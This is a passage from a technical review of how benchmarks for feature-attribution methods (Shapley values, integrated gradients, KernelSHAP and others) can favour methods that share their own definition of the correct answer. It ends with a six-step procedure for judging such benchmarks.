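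The treatment of negative scores can thus decide whether a method passes or fails. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried leaving them unchanged, setting them to zero and taking absolute values. For each method they kept the treatment that left the fewest needed inputs below the controls: absolute values for integrated gradients, zeros for KernelSHAP and feature permutation, and unchanged scores for SHAP-IQ. Each failure rate reported above is therefore the lowest of three, and probably somewhat optimistic.

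A second version of the GCR uses pairs of values. For methods that score only single inputs, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied the scores to fill the table of pairs.

| Method | Fidelity, single inputs | Fidelity, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| Grad-CAM (uses one internal layer) | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 51.1% | 67.0% |
| Feature permutation | 58.2% | 64.0% |
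| Integrated gradients | 50.1% | 63.4% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52.9% | 60.5% |

Always predicting the more common class would be right for about 77% of rows, averaged over the 21 complete datasets. Even the best GCR did no better than this, unless the reported figures give both classes equal weight. A later conference paper, *A Global Dataset-Specific Any-Order Minimal Expectation Baseline for Saliency Scores* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025), proposes a baseline for the minimum that saliency scores should achieve on each dataset.

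### Do perturbation methods suit AND-OR tasks?

Feature permutation, KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ had especially good GCR fidelity on datasets that combined AND and OR, but did rather badly in many other scenarios. Schwenke and Atzmueller conjecture that this is because the methods' assumptions fit AND-OR tasks, but they don't specify the assumptions.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues explain their results similarly. They say that Shapley methods assume additive contributions, and that this assumption is valid for formulas with only AND and OR. Neither gate is additive, but an input's effects can't cancel as they do in XOR.

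The overall rankings don't support a general advantage on AND-OR tasks. The table gives each method's average rank among the 14 methods, where lower is better. These ranks are based on four groups of measures, including GCR fidelity.

| Method | AND | OR | AND-OR | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 4.50 | 5.06 | 2.44 | 4.75 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.69 | 9.31 | 3.94 | 8.75 |
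| Feature permutation | 7.81 | 8.94 | 7.81 | 3.50 |
| SHAP-IQ | 5.75 | 8.06 | 8.19 | 9.38 |

On AND-OR, KernelSHAP came second to integrated gradients, while feature permutation and SHAP-IQ came eighth and ninth. Feature permutation was the best method on XOR, where changing either input of a two-input gate always flips its output. If the conjecture were right, KernelSHAP should also do well on AND or OR alone, but its ranks there are mediocre or worse. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and a method can fall in rank only because others improved.

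The results of Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues don't show that Shapley methods are especially suited to AND/OR formulas either, because adding XOR and NOT increased the error of the Shapley methods and integrated gradients by about the same percentage.

The GCR adds up weights, so it may favour methods whose scores behave like additive contributions. Schwenke and Atzmueller concede that the structure of an evaluation can favour similar methods, and say that other classifiers could replace the GCR. With single inputs, the GCR amounts to a weighted vote, which can get at most 11 of the 16 input combinations right for an XOR of two XORs. Low fidelity on that task is therefore partly due to the GCR.

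The version that uses pairs has an unusual advantage on AND-OR tasks. The scenario has only two formulas, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) and (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄). In the first, every true row has two 1s in the same AND gate, which no false row has, and every false row has a 0 in each gate, which no true row has. So every row contains a pair of values that never occurs in the other class, and that pair should add nothing to the other class's total. The second formula has the same property.

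As a result, a method that gave every input the same positive score in every row would produce a GCR with perfect fidelity on both formulas, although its scores would explain nothing. None of the other four-input formulas has this property for both classes. High fidelity on AND-OR is therefore little evidence that a method's scores are informative. The property doesn't explain why perturbation methods did better than others on AND-OR, because every method could benefit from it.

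The sample is small too. Each AND-OR formula has only 16 combinations of relevant inputs, and the main results for the two formulas come from at most 80 original networks.

### Are images and text mostly AND-OR?

Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that many real tasks resemble AND-OR, which could explain why feature permutation and KernelSHAP are popular. An object in an image is a combination of parts (AND), and each part can take many forms or appear in many places (OR). Parts rarely exclude one another, since a photograph of a dog can also contain a cat. They make a similar argument about words and meanings, and regard XOR as an exception. They didn't test any of this on images or text.

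Whether the argument holds depends on what counts as an input. It is plausible for parts of objects, but perturbation methods often score pixels. An edge is a place where neighbouring pixels differ, which for two black-or-white pixels is XOR. A shape that can be either lighter or darker than its background has the same structure. In text, "not" can reverse the effect of the word after it.

The ProxySPEX experiments provide some indirect evidence that XOR is uncommon in sentiment analysis and image captioning. In the samples tested, large interactions usually came with large terms for smaller groups of the same features, which a pure XOR would lack. The experiments did not test individual pixels, so XOR could still be common among them.

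## Checking whether a benchmark rewards likeness to its own scoring rule

B-ReX did best on a benchmark that used responsibility, the quantity B-ReX estimates, as the correct answer. GCR fidelity may similarly favour scores that add up like votes. A benchmark's definition of the correct answer is often itself an attribution method, so a high score may mean only that two formulas agree.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which to use.

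Some researchers deliberately design an attribution method to match the measure that scores it. Deletion and insertion are two popular measures for images. Deletion masks pixels from the highest attribution score down and tracks how fast the model's output falls, while insertion restores them to an empty image in the same order. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on smoothed versions of both. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to a similar case, in which the method GreedyAS optimises the robustness measure that its creators introduced alongside it. A method tuned to deletion can still help someone find which pixels to mask to lower the output fastest, but its deletion score is little evidence that it answers other questions well.

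The overlap is usually less obvious. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that leave-one-out is a special case of a common measure of fidelity, so any benchmark that applies this measure to single features compares each method's scores with leave-one-out scores.

### A small step or a removal

A framework published in September 2026 shows how much the definition can matter. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a neural network on three features, each with levels 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The label is true if

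0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They define a feature's true importance as the fall in the network's output when that feature drops by one level, a hundredth of its range. To compare a method's scores with these values, they scale each set to shares that add up to 1, take the smaller of the two shares for each feature, and add these up. Identical shares give a similarity of 1.

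| Method | What it compares the input with | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | an infinitely small change | 0.980 |
| LORE | 1,000 generated inputs nearby | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | zero | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | zero | 0.601 |
| LIME | zero | 0.560 |

As the step shrinks to zero, the one-level change divided by the step size approaches the gradient. Scaling to shares removes the step size, so the gradient method was almost certain to win. The four methods that use a reference value of zero all scored between 0.56 and 0.64. KernelSHAP used only 25 samples, but three features have just six subsets besides the empty and full ones, so sampling error probably explains little of its low score. Integrated gradients, which doesn't sample subsets, scored only slightly higher.

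The two definitions must disagree when a function levels off. At the input (1, 0.2, 0.2), the sum in the formula above, before the threshold is applied, equals 0.616, of which x₁ contributes 0.5. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one level reduces the sum by only 0.00006. Lowering x₂ by one level reduces it by 0.0037, and lowering x₃ by one level reduces it by 0.0019.

| Scores | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Similarity to one-level drop | Similarity to removal |
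| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-level drop | 1% | 66% | 33% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Removal to zero | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.20 | 1 |

Leave-one-out, exact Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the shares in the last row because this sum is additive. Those shares correctly describe where the 0.616 comes from, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a slightly lower value. More sampling could not raise the 0.20. Even on a linear function, the two definitions give the same shares only if all the features that matter have the same value.

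Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give four reasons for the small step. It doesn't require a reference value, keeps the altered input within the valid range, measures the trained model directly, and works for many other formulas. They also wanted scores for single predictions, whereas earlier tabular benchmarks had treated a formula's weights as the right answer for every input.

Measuring the model directly is an advantage because the network may not have learned the formula exactly. The first two reasons are weaker here. The next lower level is a kind of reference value, and a feature already at 0 has no lower level. The grid also includes zero for every feature, so setting a feature to zero would have stayed within the valid range too.

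The small step also causes a problem for classifiers, because one level can change the sum by at most 0.008. For a perfect classifier that output only 0 or 1, the true importance of every feature would be zero, except for inputs just above the threshold. The benchmark gives useful values only because the network outputs a probability that changes smoothly.

For images, the same framework defines importance differently. The inputs are silhouettes of cartoon birds, and the importance of a part, such as the beak or tail, is the change in output when the whole part is removed. This is leave-one-out applied to parts, and it avoids the usual off-distribution problem because the training images include birds with missing parts. The gradient method no longer led on this task, with a similarity of 0.378, compared with 0.380 for integrated gradients and 0.342 for KernelSHAP. On a second measure, where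 random attributions score 0.5, the gradient method scored 0.500, KernelSHAP 0.848 and LIME 0.932.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different families of methods suit different kinds of data. However, the definition of importance changed along with the data, so either change could explain the results. KernelSHAP and LIME also had an advantage on the second measure because they scored whole segments produced by an algorithm that separates the bird from its background.

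### Changing the replacement rule changes the winner

A cleaner test keeps the model, data and methods the same and changes only the benchmark. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, did this early on with a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They compared three methods:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in output.
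- Marg replaces the word with alternatives that a language model considers likely, and averages the results.
- HEDGE keeps a stretch of text, replaces everything else with a padding symbol, and measures how clearly the model still favours one class.

Each method received two scores. AOPC is the average fall in the predicted probability after changing the highest-scoring words, and AUC is the area under the probability curve as more words change. When AOPC is computed by deleting a single word, it equals that word's leave-one-out score.

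| How the benchmark changes words | Measure | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes important words | AOPC, higher is better | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes important words | AUC, lower is better | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | AOPC, higher is better | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | AUC, lower is better | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
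| Pads unimportant words | AOPC, higher is better | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Pads unimportant words | AUC, higher is better | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method won when the benchmark altered text the same way the method does. The comparison between leave-one-out and Marg is the clearest because only the replacement rule changed, although Marg's lead on AOPC was small. HEDGE won only after Ju and colleagues also changed which words the benchmark altered, so its wins show the combined effect of both changes.

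Later work found the same effect in images. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared KernelSHAP with two gradient-based methods, Saliency and LRP, on a measure like deletion. On handwritten digits, switching the replacement from random noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. They then searched 18 common combinations of settings for ones that favoured a chosen method. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three score best, though even at its best KernelSHAP beat Saliency only narrowly, with 19.55 against 19.95 (lower is better). On the ImageNet photographs, Saliency scored best whichever method they tried to favour.

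Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings. This makes it harder to pick a setting that favors a particular method, but the result still depends on which settings count as reasonable. The average also combines ranks that measure different things, so a method that correctly measures the effect of blurring could rank below one that is mediocre under every scoring rule.

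Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier with 11 replacement rules, and the deletion ranking again depended heavily on the rule. They also proved that this happens on linear models. If the benchmark sets features to zero, the best possible deletion score goes to methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, as integrated gradients and occlusion do. If it adds random noise to the features, the best score goes to methods that use the weights alone, such as the plain gradient. (The noise in their statement is never negative, so with positive weights it raises the output. The second result therefore seems to require counting the size of the change, whether up or down.)

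The courier model shows why. For an order with 2 kilometres and 5 stops, setting the distance to zero takes 6 minutes off the prediction and setting the stops to zero takes off 10, so stops rank first. But the same amount of noise changes the prediction more when added to distance, at 3 minutes per kilometre, than when added to stops, at 2 minutes each.

Insertion rankings were much more stable across the 11 rules, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion mostly rewards whichever method gets the images out of that region fastest. A ranking can therefore stay the same under different replacement rules because every rule shares this flaw.

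Realistic replacements have a different flaw. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow, so the test removes it, but an image generator filling the gap will probably paint more snow. The classifier's output then stays high, and the correct explanation gets a poor score.

### Retraining and signs

Retraining the model after removing features avoids off-distribution inputs, but it still relies on a particular definition of a correct answer. The standard version, remove-and-retrain, deletes from every example the features that an attribution method scores highest, then trains a new model. The more accuracy falls, the better the method is rated. Many popular methods did no better than random on this test in 2019.

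*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this result to negative scores. Part of an object may get a negative score for the correct class because it is even stronger evidence for another class. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves such parts in place, and the new model can learn the label from them. In effect, the test measures whether a method found every feature useful for the task, including features the original model ignored.

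The proposed alternative is to keep the highest-scoring features, which tests whether those features are enough to make good predictions. In an experiment with integrated gradients that removed 90% of each image, keeping the highest-scoring tenth gave over 20% higher accuracy after retraining than keeping the lowest-scoring tenth. Removing features by the absolute size of their scores, which counts large negative scores as important, lowered accuracy to 6% below the result for random removal, so the same scores now looked better than random.

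Cai and colleagues also warn against evaluating a method with a reference value other than its own, because the scores only have meaning relative to that reference. Ju and colleagues' results support the opposite advice, because a benchmark favours methods that share its rule. Both points are right, but for different purposes. A benchmark has to use a method's own rule to test whether the method calculates what it is supposed to. Before choosing between methods with different rules, someone has to decide which kind of change matters.

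### Known distributions

Researchers can calculate some definitions exactly on synthetic data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, which draws features from known distributions with an adjustable correlation. It can therefore calculate conditional averages that researchers can only estimate on real data.

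XAI-Bench uses five measures instead of a single correct answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between a method's scores and the size of each feature's leave-one-out effect. Monotonicity adds features in order of score and checks whether each contributes less than the one before. Infidelity adds noise to the input and compares the change in output with the change the scores predict. The other two measures are remove-and-retrain and the correlation with exact Shapley values. The table gives results for a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5.

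| Measure | SHAP | SHAPR | MAPLE | breakDown | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.651 | **0.799** | 0.478 | 0.110 | 0.002 |
| Monotonicity | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.543 | **0.562** | 0.525 |
| Remove-and-retrain | 0.455 | **0.465** | 0.432 | 0.329 | 0.380 |
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | 0.810 | **0.930** | 0.530 | −0.127 | 0.004 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.036 | **0.019** | 0.126 | 0.114 |

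breakDown came first on monotonicity but did worse than random scores on remove-and-retrain, infidelity and the correlation with exact Shapley values. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown builds its explanation by repeatedly choosing the feature with the greatest effect, which is close to what monotonicity checks. The win means little anyway, because random scores got 0.525 and the standard deviations were about 0.02. The printed formula for monotonicity also rewards contributions that grow, the opposite of the description in the text.

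### Hand-built networks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set every weight of a network by hand so that they don't have to guess what it has learned. Their main network counts the pixels of several target colours and reports which colour is most common. A correct attribution gives equal importance to every pixel in a coloured patch and none to the background.

They argue that designing the data alone isn't enough. In one of their experiments, the label depended on objects in the centre and at the edge of an image. A trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an explanation that correctly ignored the central ones would have been wrong according to the benchmark.

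Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the AttributionLab test only when their reference value was the background colour, a dark grey, and failed with the more usual black. Zhang and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that choosing the right reference is essential. But part of the success was automatic, because replacing a background pixel with the background colour changes nothing, so the pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it.

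AttributionLab can also be used to test benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ranked methods by how well they matched the designed answer and by three measures that alter the input, then correlated the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network, one that is unaffected by colours it wasn't designed for and one that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. Sensitivity-N, the third measure, compares the total score of a random set of pixels with the effect of removing them.

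| Measure | Network ignores unknown colours | Network responds unpredictably |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With unpredictable responses, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the designed one, which fits Picard and colleagues' finding that insertion relies on off-distribution images. Even without unpredictable responses, no measure reproduced the designed ranking. The main task also can't test how a method handles redundant patches or patches that matter only in combination, because each pixel simply adds to the count for its colour before the last step turns the counts into probabilities.

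### Planted features

Many benchmarks plant a feature in otherwise natural data and check whether attribution methods find it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the whole shape as the correct answer. This assumes the model uses the whole shape. Zhang and colleagues' objection applies here, because a network could recognise a square by its corners alone.

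In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues forced a model to use the planted feature. They randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that the birds gave no information about the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A model that does much better than chance on new images must be using the alteration.

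Of 100 such models, 70% reached an accuracy above 95%. When a model is that accurate, almost all of the attribution should fall on the region that the alteration could affect. SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it put only 69% of the attribution there, and the region already covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better than the absence of one, although a model can use either as evidence.

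This design specifies where the scores should fall but not how large each one should be, so it is less likely to share a formula with one of the methods. But when the original labels are partly kept, the bird and the watermark are both informative. Zhou and colleagues then define the correct split using Shapley values of the model's accuracy, which again gives an advantage to methods based on Shapley values. Under their definition, if each label has an 80% chance of being kept, the altered region should get at least 70% of the attribution.

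For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that plants shortcut words, verifies that the trained model uses them, and then checks whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. They prefer this to using words that people mark as evidence, because those annotations can't show what a model relies on. Other experiments by Ju and colleagues support this view. When they blanked out the questions in a reading test, a model still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time. An explanation that gave the question little weight could therefore be accurate, even though no human annotator would agree.

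### What a failure can prove

The best defence of synthetic tests is that they can refute a method, even though they can't certify one. As Zhang and colleagues explain, if a method is supposed to work for a whole class of models, one hand-built model on which it fails is a counterexample. Passing the test proves very little, because trained networks may differ from the hand-built one in ways that matter. Zhou and colleagues similarly compare their datasets to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on each part of a program.

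Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, add that a method's failure under ideal conditions is a reason to worry about it in practice. They know the exact relationship between inputs and labels in their synthetic tasks, so neither noisy data nor a badly trained model can explain a failure. However, they define the correct answer as the smallest set of features whose values determine the label. Shapley values can fail that test even when calculated exactly, as the logical examples showed.

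A poor score counts against a method only if the method is meant to estimate what the benchmark measures. KernelSHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, so its large errors on plain AND gates count against it, because the benchmark used exact Shapley values with a matching reference there. Its score of 0.601 for similarity to a one-level drop doesn't count against it, because it isn't meant to measure small changes. An estimator should be tested against a ground truth with the same formula, as when researchers tested additive explainers on additive models. But the resulting ranking shouldn't be used to choose between methods that estimate different things.

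### A procedure for judging a benchmark

1. Write the benchmark's ground truth as a formula. Include the replacement rule, the features it removes together, and how it treats signs.
2. Write each method's formula next to it. If one of them is the same, or nearly so, expect that method to win.
3. Change the benchmark's replacement rule and see whether the ranking holds. If it does, check that the score doesn't come mostly from off-distribution inputs.
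4. Include an exact version of each estimator. Any error that remains comes from a difference in definition.
5. Vary the task. Include additive functions, redundant features, complementary features and XOR.
6. Name the decision that the scores should support, and check that the ground truth measures something relevant to it.

For example, XAI-Bench measures how well attributions correlate with exact Shapley values computed using conditional replacement. SHAPR estimates these same values, while SHAP uses marginal replacement, so steps 1 and 2 imply that SHAPR should score higher when features are correlated. It did, with 0.930 to SHAP's 0.810. This is good evidence that SHAPR approximates its target, but it doesn't provide evidence that SHAPR's explanations are more useful.

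The difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values is easy to calculate for a simple model. Suppose two standardised, normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.5, the model is f = x₂, and the input is (1, 1). The marginal values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.75, because knowing x₁ helps to predict x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are 0.45 and 0.55. Scored against conditional values, even an exact marginal calculation would look less accurate as correlation rises.

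In a recent replication, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) ran five methods on XAI-Bench and found that MAPLE did better than the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. They also report that correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. If their ground truth used conditional replacement, some of the decline in SHAP's results would come from how the ground truth was defined.

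Step 3 is simple because XAI-Bench provides marginal versions of its measures. If SHAP overtakes SHAPR on the marginal version, the original ranking reflected the replacement rule. For step 4, the library includes a brute-force version of KernelSHAP. The difference between its results and those of ordinary KernelSHAP is sampling error, while its difference from the ground truth is mostly due to the definition.

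Step 5 exposes a limitation of XAI-Bench. Three of its four kinds of label function are sums of single-feature terms, and the fourth is a linear function whose weights reverse when the sum of the features changes sign. A method could do well on most of these tasks and still fail on AND, OR or XOR, so a user who expects interactions should add tasks of this kind.

For step 6, Liu and colleagues follow Chen, Janizek and their colleagues in recommending marginal replacement for loan refusals and conditional replacement for gene discovery. A lender who chose SHAPR because of its 0.930 result would rely on the version of the benchmark that Liu and colleagues recommend for gene discovery.
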